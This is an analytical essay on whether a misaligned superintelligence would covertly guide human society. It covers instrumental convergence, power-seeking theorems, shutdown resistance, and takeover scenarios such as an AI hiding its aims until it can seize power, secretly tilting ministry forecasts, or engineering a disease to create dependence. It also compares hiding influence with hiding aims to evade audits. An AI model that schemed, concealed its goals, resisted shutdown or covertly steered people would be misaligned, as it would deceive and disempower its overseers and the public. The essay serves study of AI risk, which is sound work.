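# Whether a superintelligent AI would covertly guide human society rather than destroy it

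## What the question asks and the ideas behind it

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen to humanity if people built a machine far more capable than themselves, with goals of its own. Much of the writing is about whether everyone would die. But the machine might instead leave people alive and their parliaments and companies in place, and steer what they do without their noticing.

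Suppose such a machine wants most of a country's electricity for its own computers. It could get the electricity in three ways. It could kill the people who use it now. It could announce that it is in charge, ration the supply by decree and send drones after anyone who cheats. Or it could lead people to choose what it wants by writing the forecasts the energy ministry relies on, helping the careers of officials who favour data centres, and giving the public good reasons to want more power stations. Parliament would then vote to build them, without the machine having to give any orders.

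Human extinction, open rule by an AI, and covert guidance are different predictions, though people often group them together as "AI takes over". To kill everyone, an AI would need a weapon and, if it intended to survive afterwards, power stations and chip factories that run without people. To rule openly, it would need force that people could never defeat, since everyone would know whom to resist. Covert guidance would take less hardware, but the AI would need to be very good at persuasion, have a place inside important institutions, and keep its influence secret for as long as it guided society.

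The three would also look different to the people living through them. Nobody could miss a massacre or a machine dictatorship, but a country under hidden guidance would look like an ordinary country with many data centres. This makes hidden guidance hard to refute, so anyone who predicts it needs better grounds than the lack of evidence against it.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and persuasion. A single such system would outdo the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at planning a campaign and the best party managers at winning votes. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels at only one task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the term, told Coda Story that it covers scientific creativity, common sense and general wisdom. The Machine Intelligence Research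 Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns against building such systems, adds economic and military ability in *The Problem* (2024).

People tend to overlook persuasion when they think about intelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, complained in a draft book chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006). He wrote that the word "intelligence" makes people picture book-smarts, such as skill at chess and abstract mathematics, and forget that predicting and manipulating other people is cognitive work too. On his scale from amoeba to human, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits inside a small dot. If he is right about that, we can infer little from the gap between a gifted politician and an ordinary voter about how far a superintelligence could outclass both.

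A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. For example, a company might train a system to reduce customer complaints and end up with one that hides the complaints form. That system functions properly but pursues the wrong goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly uses the word only for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives, which excludes malfunctions. An AI that faithfully helps a general stage a coup is not misaligned either, because it is doing what its user intended. For this reason, the research group Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treats takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls the AI as separate dangers.

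A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses deliberately odd final goals to show how little an AI need resemble a person, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible. His example of an instrumental goal is filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do this, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about. Survival can also be an instrumental goal. An AI that places no value on its own existence might still try to stay in operation, because it couldn't keep counting sand if someone switched it off.

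The same distinction applies to how an AI regards people. An AI whose final goal includes human welfare has a lasting reason to keep people alive, whereas one that keeps them alive to run the power stations loses that reason once robots can do the job.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both could use more electricity. According to Bostrom, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these shared goals because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

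A takeover happens when one or more AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs against the will of humans, openly or in secret. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, which would include money, weapons and the trust of officials. An AI has taken over if it captures the world's arsenals and starts issuing orders, or if it controls the advice, money and communications that every government depends on, even if no minister refuses it anything. In the second case, "against the will of humans" has to mean against what people would choose if they knew about the AI's control.

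In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risks of misaligned AI, does not count it as takeover when AIs gain power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. By his definition, an AI that gets rich by selling cures and honours its contracts has not taken over, though it may have become very influential.

None of this mentions deaths. Whether an AI gains power is a separate question from what it does with people once it has power, but writers on the subject have often settled both with one argument.

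### From Good to the present

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) described machines quietly steering the world economy for humanity's own good before theorists took up the idea of hidden guidance. The theory starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

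Good was hopeful about such a machine, and opened his paper by writing that the survival of man depended on building it early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often cut from the quotation. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, Barrat reports that Good had already supposed in 1962 that such machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so to make up for the problems their own existence caused. This is an early description of machines guiding a society, though not in secret.

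In 1998, at eighty-two, he reversed himself. In a biographical note written for an award ceremony but never read out there, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. The note mentions extinction and takeover together, as if one came with the other.

A superintelligent AI could rule human society openly without destroying it. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, discusses how anyone could control a machine significantly more intelligent than any human being, and cites the novel *Colossus* as an example. In the novel, the computer that manages America's nuclear weapons uses them to rule the world openly, over a population that is still mostly alive.

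By 1999, people were discussing by email the argument that a superintelligence would kill humans without malice. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, could not see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom had asked him why not, since if it were even slightly better off with our atoms, everyone could be dead unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical. Brown replied that it would invent its own ethics long before it deserved to be called a superintelligence, and the disagreement has changed little since.

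Yudkowsky (2008) famously made the point in his chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He restated it years later in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. In the version that Caplan (2016) reproduces, a machine wants only paperclips, and leaving you alive would mean giving up the paperclips it could have made out of you.

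The remark is best read as a point about opportunity cost. It explains why a machine could harm people without hating them, but it doesn't specify how much the machine would give up by sparing them, which might be a lot or might be trivial next to everything else within its reach. It also treats people only as raw material, when for some time at least the machine would need them alive to mine ore, maintain the power grid and sign permits.

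Yudkowsky's chapter also describes a mistake that threatens every position in this debate, including his own, which he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. The fallacy is to argue that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to build them. One of his examples is the bare argument that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could overwhelm human resistance. The argument that an AI would secretly steer society because it could has the same flaw.

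Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide public. *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow's philosophical examination of the argument, quotes its conclusion that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, though many readers took it to mean that. Carlsmith uses the term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and people who live on forever under a power they cannot remove may have lost that potential. He built his own case on this wider notion. Its six premises run from the feasibility of such systems to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and none includes the claim that the AI kills people.

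Since 2023, researchers have openly disputed whether humans who lost power to AI would also lose their lives. Some still expect that they would. The leading statement of 2023, from the Center for AI Safety, referred to "the risk of extinction from AI". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who are the three most cited living scientists in the field by MIRI's account. MIRI goes further and expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

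Others accept the premise of a takeover but doubt that the AI would kill everyone. Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by MIRI's Nate Soares, one commenter granted that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. Greenblatt's notes give similar estimates. He guesses that, given a takeover by misaligned AIs, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. A good part of his doubt that everyone would die comes from his view that an AI with that much power could keep people alive using a small share of its resources.

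He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and one commenter beneath them could not put the chance that such an AI would care about people even a little above 10–15%. So the figures deserve no great weight as figures. They do show what follows if he is roughly right: in about three takeovers out of four there would be survivors, and somebody has to say what becomes of them. (Even his count of the dead has a blurred edge. It includes people whom an AI alters without their consent until they are effectively someone else, for instance by rewiring every brain to approve of it. He thinks that unlikely.)

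Hidden influence appears even in accounts that end in extinction, such as the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the summary in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a superintelligence releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for the cures. Yudkowsky and Soares are careful not to present this as a forecast. But for part of the story, people willingly give the AI what it wants, for reasons it has manufactured. An observer at that point would see hidden guidance, though whether it stayed that way would depend on what the AI did next.

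### Three questions in one

"Would a superintelligence guide us in secret?" is therefore too broad to answer as a single question. It contains three questions, and people who agree on one can disagree on the next.

A superintelligent AI might not want control over human affairs. It could have a goal that it can achieve without involving people, such as proving a particular theorem, and so have little use for government of any kind. The usual reason for thinking it would want control anyway is instrumental convergence.

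Part of the question is whether a superintelligent AI would hide while it was gaining control. An AI that people can still switch off has an obvious motive to seem harmless. If it hides while gathering the means to seize power openly later, that is covert preparation. The cancer story is one example, and another would be a system that behaves impeccably until it has its own factories.

Covert guidance is lasting influence over a society's main choices, where people do not know of the influence or its aim. It depends on an AI continuing to hide after its covert preparation is over. An AI that fears being switched off has a reason to hide for as long as people can switch it off. Once it has nothing left to fear from people, it needs some other reason to keep hiding, and anyone who predicts that it would do so has to supply one.

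Lasting covert guidance of this kind requires a yes to all three questions, and each added condition lowers the probability. As an illustration, even odds at every step would give a one in eight chance, before considering whether the AI could succeed. A person can also be confident of the first two and think the last absurd, which is close to the classic story in which the AI pretends to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop.

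All three questions assume that a superintelligence exists and has goals of its own, and both assumptions are open to doubt. A system might excel at every task people give it and have no goals beyond those tasks. Carlsmith's argument requires AIs that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and that understand how power over humans would affect those plans. He treats the arrival of such systems as a premise that needs support. By multiplying the probabilities of his six premises, he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. A reader who finds even 5% too high can still ask what a misaligned superintelligence would do if one existed.

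## The possible end-states and what counts as covert guidance

Four questions distinguish most of the futures people have imagined after superintelligence. Do people survive? Who makes the decisive choices, such as how a society uses its land, energy and weapons? Do people know who makes those choices? Does the AI value people's welfare for its own sake?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A dictator AI might care about its subjects, and an AI that cares about nobody might leave elections alone because they don't affect anything it wants. The question of survival is also ambiguous, because "some people survive" could mean eight billion people or a small breeding colony, and humanity may survive this century but not the next.

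*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Inoue, applies Aristotle's classification of governments to AI. Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and whose benefit they rule for, so a lone ruler who serves the common good is a king and one who serves himself is a tyrant. In Inoue's scheme, a single dominant superintelligence would resemble a philosopher king if its makers had aligned it with human values. If they had failed, it would resemble a tyrant or end humanity. Aristotle's scheme leaves out whether the subjects know who rules them, presumably because a human ruler would have struggled to govern in secret. An AI that works through other people's decisions could rule without their knowing.

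### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) gave the best-known list of such futures, describing twelve to help readers work out what they would want. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in one line. The twelve compare roughly as follows on the four questions.

| Scenario | Do people survive? | Who makes the decisive choices? | Do people know it? | Does the AI value their welfare? |
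|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, perhaps in falling numbers | Many rich AIs; people decide within their own zones | Yes | Not necessarily, but the AIs respect property |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | One AI | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Yes | People | Yes | No superintelligence exists |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, unless they destroy themselves | People, except on building another superintelligence | They may know of the AI but miss its sabotage | No |
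| Protector god | Yes | People on most matters, the AI on the gravest | Mostly not | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Depends on the AI's controllers | The humans who control the AI | Depends on the controllers | Unsettled; the controllers decide what it does |
| Conquerors | No | One or more AIs | Perhaps only when it is too late | No |
| Descendants | No, they die out over generations | AIs | They know of the AIs, but perhaps not their aims | Apparently, though the AIs may be pretending |
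| Zookeeper | Some do | One AI | Yes | Barely; it keeps them alive and interesting to watch |
| 1984 | Yes | A human surveillance state | Yes | No superintelligence exists |
| Reversion | Yes | People | Yes | No superintelligence exists |
| Self-destruction | No | People | Yes | No superintelligence exists |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, since Tegmark was not answering these four questions.

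The last three scenarios contain no superintelligence, so we can't learn from them what one would do. In "1984", a worldwide surveillance state bans the research that would lead to superintelligence. In "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, and in "Self-destruction" they wipe themselves out before building a superintelligence, for instance with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. In the egalitarian utopia, robots do the work and no superintelligence exists either, though Tegmark doubts that this could last. The enslaved god is a superintelligence, but its human controllers confine it and decide how to use its inventions.

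That leaves seven scenarios in which a superintelligence acts on its own, and in two of them it works mostly out of sight. The protector god tries to make people happy while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. Tegmark imagines that such an AI might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke had it existed in the 1930s, and that it could give people ideas for useful inventions in their sleep. It might also hold back human technology to keep its own far enough ahead to avoid detection.

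The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It might start by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers pressed on, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of their progress.

Neither the protector god nor the gatekeeper is quite an AI that secretly steers a whole society towards a goal unrelated to human welfare, like the machine that seeks a country's electricity. The protector god steers widely but aims to make people happy, and the gatekeeper steers very little, though it is indifferent to people. Tegmark comes closer in an objection to his own libertarian utopia, where people have set aside zones in which nobody may sell land to a machine. He points out that superhumanly persuasive AIs could entice the residents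 to campaign to change that rule.

Tegmark calls his list incomplete, and it omits an AI that takes no interest in people. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, tells a story about an AI named Tóngzhì that outgrows its android body, spreads into the material world and coexists peacefully with everything else. He thinks it perhaps more likely that such an AI would ignore us, as we ignore the bacteria in our gut. An AI that ignored us could still harm us without meaning to, as people kill gut bacteria when they take antibiotics.

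Inoue points out that lists of this kind are thought experiments and that no observation can yet confirm them. They don't show how likely any scenario is, so covert guidance is not more probable because two of the twelve entries describe it.

### An exact definition

Covert guidance is lasting influence by an AI over a society's main choices, where people do not know of the influence or its aim. Each part of this definition excludes some cases.

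The influence must be the AI's own, meaning that it serves an aim the AI pursues for itself and that no human can overrule. The aim may have come from the AI's makers, as the protector god's probably would, provided they no longer control the AI.

Influence here means that the society would have chosen differently without the AI, and that the AI acts as it does because of how its actions affect those choices. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as aspects of manipulation. Covert guidance requires intent and covertness but not harm, since a protector god that protects people well is still guiding them covertly.

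A society's main choices include who governs it, whether it goes to war, what it builds and what it allows AI to do. An AI that secretly persuades one town to build a bypass does not count as guiding a society. The gatekeeper is a borderline case because it controls only one decision, whether to build a superintelligence, but that decision is so large that it seems right to count the gatekeeper.

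*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades losses of control over AI by severity and persistence, and covert guidance needs a good deal of both. If an AI tips one election and journalists expose it a month later, it has done something serious but hasn't guided the society for long. Any fixed number of years would be arbitrary, but a reasonable standard for "lasting" guidance is that it continues through several changes of government.

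"People do not know" means that the people who could do something about the AI lack good evidence of what it is doing and why. Others may still suspect it. In Conn's summary, many humans doubt that the protector god exists, which implies that others believe in it. Some people already believe that hidden powers run the world, and if one did, a few of them would be right by luck.

### What the AI hides

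An AI could hide its abilities, its aims, or the fact that it is influencing anyone. In the earlier example, an energy ministry gets its forecasts from an AI that wants more electricity. If the AI could persuade any minister but performs in tests like a competent civil servant, it is hiding its abilities. If the ministry knows that the AI writes the forecasts but not that it tilts them in favour of data centres, the AI is hiding its aim. If the ministry believes that the forecasts come from a firm of human consultants, but the AI runs the firm, the AI is hiding its influence.

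Researchers on AI risk have paid most attention to hidden aims. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), they use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where an AI has long-term or wide-ranging objectives and tries to hide them from people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* distinguishes "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment, from "deception", the systematic production of false beliefs. The distinction is useful because an AI might scheme extensively while making very few false statements if nobody asked it the right questions.

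For covert guidance, the AI has to hide either its influence or its aim. Hiding its abilities is neither necessary nor enough. An AI that plays dumb and then does nothing hasn't guided anyone, and an AI that everyone knows to be brilliant can still mislead them about what it wants. (Playing dumb would help, though, since people would probably check a forecaster more carefully if they knew it could outwit all of them.)

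Hiding an aim is probably easier than hiding influence. To hide its influence, the AI has to cover up payments, messages and the true authorship of documents, any of which might turn up in an audit, whereas an aim leaves no such trail if nobody can read the AI's reasoning. Tegmark gives an extreme example in a story adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A radio message from space contains a program that turns out to be an AI. The AI covers the planets with factories and builds gigantic antennas in full view of the last humans, who die convinced that it must be doing something magnificent. They never learn that the antennas exist only to send the same message on to the next civilisation.

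### Neighbouring outcomes

Covert preparation is the easiest thing to confuse with covert guidance. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) summarises a plan from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI hides its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down, then pursues its goals openly once it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. A takeover story in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the American government's ability to respond to such threats, follows the same pattern. An AI research assistant wins the trust of a company's executives by producing one breakthrough after another, and attempts a takeover once it has enough resources and influence to be confident of winning.

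The executives in that story could spend months taking the AI's suggestions, so the preparation may include a lot of hidden influence. We also can't separate the two by how long the hiding lasts. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital entity that never dies could wait over timescales that humans rarely plan for. After thirty years, the people living under such an AI couldn't tell whether its plan was complete or still under way.

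Covert guidance differs from hiding before a seizure of power in whether the AI would keep hiding once it could safely come into the open. An AI that always intends to seize power but always postpones it falls between the two. It's sensible to classify this case by its effects and call it covert guidance, because generations of people would live and die under hidden influence without the seizure ever happening.

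Open rule differs from covert guidance in that people know about it, but it isn't necessarily harsher. The benevolent dictator and the protector god both aim to make people happy. Under the dictator, everyone knows that an AI is in charge, and everyone wears a device that can monitor, sedate or execute them. Most people approve of this arrangement, and those who would like humans to shape their own society keep quiet because they know that a challenge would be suicidal. Under the protector god, the same people would see nobody to challenge, because the AI hides its role.

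Gradual disempowerment lacks the plan that covert guidance requires. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons to expect AI to take over key decisions. The first is that AIs may attempt a takeover because of the way companies develop them. The second is that people and companies have an economic incentive to put AI in charge of more and more, since it cuts costs and wins market share. If every ministry bought its forecasts from an AI supplier because that was cheaper, and twenty years later no official could produce one, people would have lost influence without any AI having sought it.

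Dependence on an AI can turn into covert guidance. A government might become unable to function without an AI that had done nothing to bring this about, and only then might the AI begin to use its position for a purpose of its own. Covert guidance would start at that point, and officials would notice nothing unusual.

A group of people could also use an AI to rule in secret, and Tegmark's book opens with a story about this. A team called the Omegas uses an AI named Prometheus to make money and shape public opinion. In passages reproduced in Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018), Prometheus makes its own films, and political commentators notice what looks like a concerted push to reduce global threats, with blockbusters about accidental nuclear war and slick documentaries about nuclear winter.

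The influence is lasting and hidden, but the Omegas set the aim, so this is human rule. Gruetzemacher's (2026) framework for handling AI emergencies covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, but at this stage the Omegas firmly control Prometheus. In one of Tegmark's continuations, they hand power to Prometheus, which later goes into hiding and erases people's knowledge that it exists. Secret human rule has then become covert guidance by an AI, though the films shown to the public might not change.

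### Hard cases

Suppose a government consults an AI on every major decision and always follows its recommendations. The AI gives its real reasons, mentions the drawbacks and answers any question truthfully. This is not covert guidance, however much influence the AI has, because people know about the influence and its purpose. They might be unwise to rely on the AI so heavily, and after a few decades they might be unable to stop, which would be gradual disempowerment.

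Honesty requires more than making true statements. An AI adviser that never lied to officials could still choose which facts to mention, and which problems to raise before an election, to bring about an outcome it had never disclosed. One test of whether its advice was open is whether the officials would carry on as before if they could read all of its reasoning. If they would be alarmed to learn what it had been working towards, it was guiding them covertly.

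A recommender system that shifts opinion with no plan is a different case. One that picks videos could make a whole country angrier without anyone noticing the cause. It may have an incentive to change its users, since predictable people are easier to keep watching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a way to define this incentive precisely, using a diagram of causes and effects. If one arrow runs from the system's choices to users' opinions, and another from those opinions to whatever the system is rewarded for, the system has an incentive to control the opinions.

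A system can have an incentive to guide people without intending to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a test under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A program that has only learned that angry videos keep people watching fails this test, so it isn't guiding anybody, although it could do enormous harm. The phrase "can understand it as" leaves room for argument, particularly about a system whose training rewards it for what users do months later. Such a system would pass the test if it worked out that a certain series of videos would turn moderates into fanatics and showed them the series for that reason.

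Suppose everyone knows that an AI runs the economy, but the AI lies about its reasons. It says it is closing farms to restore the soil, when it really wants the land for solar panels to power itself. This is open rule, because people know the AI is in charge, but by the definition it is also covert guidance, because they don't know its aim. Their consent to its rule would mean little, since they would be agreeing to a plan to restore the soil without knowing that the land was meant for the AI's power supply.

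A misstatement would count as covert guidance only if it concealed an aim that people would want to oppose, or at least debate, if they knew about it. A central banker who sounds calmer than she feels would not count.

The last case is an AI that openly promotes unusual values. Such an AI might campaign under its own name for covering the deserts with computers, arguing that thinking is the best use of sunlight, and win over most of the electorate. Many people would find this alarming, but it isn't covert, since the voters know who is persuading them and what it wants. It might still be manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that guilt trips are a classic case of manipulation that needn't be hidden, even though the most influential definition of manipulation is "hidden influence". If the AI also ran ten thousand accounts in the names of invented people to support the plan,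 that part of the campaign would be covert.

### Why "guide or destroy" is a false choice

A superintelligence could guide humanity first and destroy it later. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a research assistant that gains influence before attempting a takeover, and lists new biological weapons among the means an AI might use. Tegmark describes a gentler version in his "Descendants" scenario, where every human receives an adorable robotic child and people die out over a few generations, feeling loved. He asks how they could be sure that the robots weren't just playing along until the last human died happy, after which they would start making paperclips.

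Humanity could go extinct under hidden guidance without the AI killing anyone. The gatekeeper keeps people from building another superintelligence but is otherwise indifferent to them, so it would not try to save them from extinction if they started a nuclear war.

An AI could do something other than destroy human society or covertly guide it. In the benevolent dictator and zookeeper scenarios, people survive and know that an AI is in charge, and an AI like the one Bess describes might leave them alone altogether. So evidence that a superintelligence would spare people is not evidence that it would guide them in secret.

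## Why most goals would give an AI a reason to seek control

An AI could end up controlling people without wanting power for its own sake. The usual argument is that control would help it achieve some ordinary goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) used the word "drives" for tendencies that arise in this way, which he said an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

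Omohundro's favourite example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, and if one roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill him. More computing power would improve its play and money would buy chess tutors, so it also has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist an upgrade that made it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. None of this requires malice, because the robot's goal gives no weight to murder or theft.

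Bostrom turned this into a general argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI has a final goal and chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. We may not know what the goal is, and we can't assume that a more intelligent AI would have a kinder one.
3. Some things, such as staying in operation, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
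4. The more intelligent an AI is, the more likely it is to notice this.
5. Many intelligent AIs are therefore likely to pursue those things.

The second step rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning. In the 1999 email exchange, Brown expected a superintelligence to work out its own ethics. Bostrom would answer that even if there are moral truths a fully rational being would obey, a machine could be excellent at planning and still fail to discover them or not be motivated by them.

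The conclusion tends to become stronger when people retell it, but the weaker version is the one worth defending. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that "many" intelligent agents would pursue the shared goals. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) later published an account of his 2014 book in which whatever helps with final goals across many environments is likely to be a sub-goal of all agents.

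Bostrom lists five such goals, beginning with survival and keeping one's final goals. He considers keeping final goals more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself can lose one machine and still pursue the same goals through another copy. But an AI can sometimes gain by changing its goals and letting others see the change. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its own goals, though this does it some harm, and then shows its new goals to its enemies to deter them. Similarly, Bostrom suggests that an AI might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

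The other three instrumental goals Bostrom lists are better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that improves its own algorithms benefits in everything it does afterwards, but one with reliable expert advisers might gain too little from extra intelligence to justify the effort. Similarly, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of the brain it no longer needs. Bostrom expects the incentive to improve its thinking to be very strong when an AI has nearly unlimited ambitions and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then shape everything that came afterwards.

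The reason to seek resources seems even stronger, because better technology keeps making them easier to obtain. Once an AI can build one spacecraft that copies itself, it can gather material from much of the universe with a single launch. Even an AI that cares only about what happens on Earth could use the material to build defences, or computers for working out how to run Earth better.

### A small theorem about shutdown

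*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses mathematics to examine whether these tendencies are real or whether people project human ambition onto machines.

Suppose an AI can either let its operators switch it off or prevent them from doing so. Shutdown leads to one end-state, while staying on lets the AI settle permanently in any one of three others. If each of the four end-states is given a reward drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so three times in four the AI must stay on to reach the best one. If staying on gave it a thousand end-states to choose from, accepting shutdown would be the best choice only about one time in a thousand.

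The result holds even if the rewards aren't drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in six of them. In each of those six, swapping the rewards for shutdown and A makes staying on the better choice. Every arrangement in which shutdown is better can therefore be paired with a different one in which staying on is better, so staying on is better in at least half of all arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved in this sense that "most" reward functions favour staying on.

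We could also have swapped with B or C, so each of the six arrangements has three partners. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), uses this to raise the bound from a half to three quarters in an environment of this shape. It also suggests that in the arcade game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million, because a living Pac-Man has many more places to end up.

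Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward an AI could get from it across many possible goals. If each end-state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an AI with only one end-state available gets 0.5 on average, and an AI that can pick the best of three gets 0.75. But more power isn't always worth having. Suppose a long road leads to three end-states and a shortcut leads to two of them. The long road gives the AI more power, but the AI would do better on the shortcut for two-thirds of the possible goals.

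The proof needs several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the AI can always tell which one it is in.
- The AI acts perfectly, always choosing whatever will bring the most reward.
- Rewards depend on which states the AI reaches. (A rule such as "never lie" is awkward to express this way, because it concerns how the AI gets there.)
- The end-states behind one choice must include a copy of those behind the other, meaning that we could relabel the smaller set so that it fitted inside the larger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states a version of this condition in which the options left open by one act contain a copy of those left open by another.
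- In the version that covers shutdown, the AI cares only about its average reward in the long run. If it cared only about the very next step, the bias would disappear, since staying on and shutting down each lead to one next state and either could have the higher reward.

The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that it may be hard to specify a reward from the harmless minority. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AIs would seek power, and that they "do not yet formally understand" when or why an agent that seeks power would disempower others.

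Turner has since become more critical of this work, and now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. He admits he was wrong to disagree with a critic who had told him so. The critic had asked what the optimal policy for human reproduction would be. That policy would probably involve being born with enormous knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner still finds the theorems interesting, and he thinks the 2022 paper is more likely to apply to realistic systems because it relies less on perfect behaviour. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

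The theorem is still useful as a starting point. If all we know about an AI is that it plans far ahead for some goal, we should guess that shutdown wouldn't serve that goal. But the theorem is of little use for predicting how an AI will behave if its developers trained it to accept shutdown, because that training is evidence about which goal the AI has, and the theorem leaves that open.

### How strong are the reasons?

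In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out what it would tend to choose. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and prefer choices that give it more options later. A coin toss illustrates the bias against chance. If an AI can choose A, B, or a coin toss between them, the toss is worth the average of the two, so it can't be better than both.

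These are biases, though, and may be too weak to matter when an AI has a definite desire to the contrary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown without such a bias. If a goal requires the AI to work for ten years and people stop it after two, less of the goal gets done, whatever the goal is. That seems right for goals that need this AI, or a copy of it, to keep working. But an AI that just wants someone to cure malaria might willingly hand over to a better successor.

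An AI can also recognise shutdown as a loss and still accept it for something it wants more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that survival can help with one of them without helping with them as a whole. Suppose an AI wants to finish a company's accounts and to obey the company's staff. If the staff tell it to shut down, resisting would help with the first goal but go against the second. We can't predict what it will do unless we know how much it cares about each.

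*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a broader objection, that stories about instrumental convergence assume one overriding goal, when working agents have many values that force them to compromise. It argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips would never get beyond a very small niche. This is a good reason to doubt that a real AI would pursue only paperclips. But an AI with many aims would still have uses for resources such as electricity, and compromise among those aims would protect people only if at least one of the aims concerned them.

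Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Countries seek power, but they don't obliterate every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. This weakens the argument that a power-seeking AI would seek human extinction, but not the argument that an AI would seek power.

### Would an AI protect its goals?

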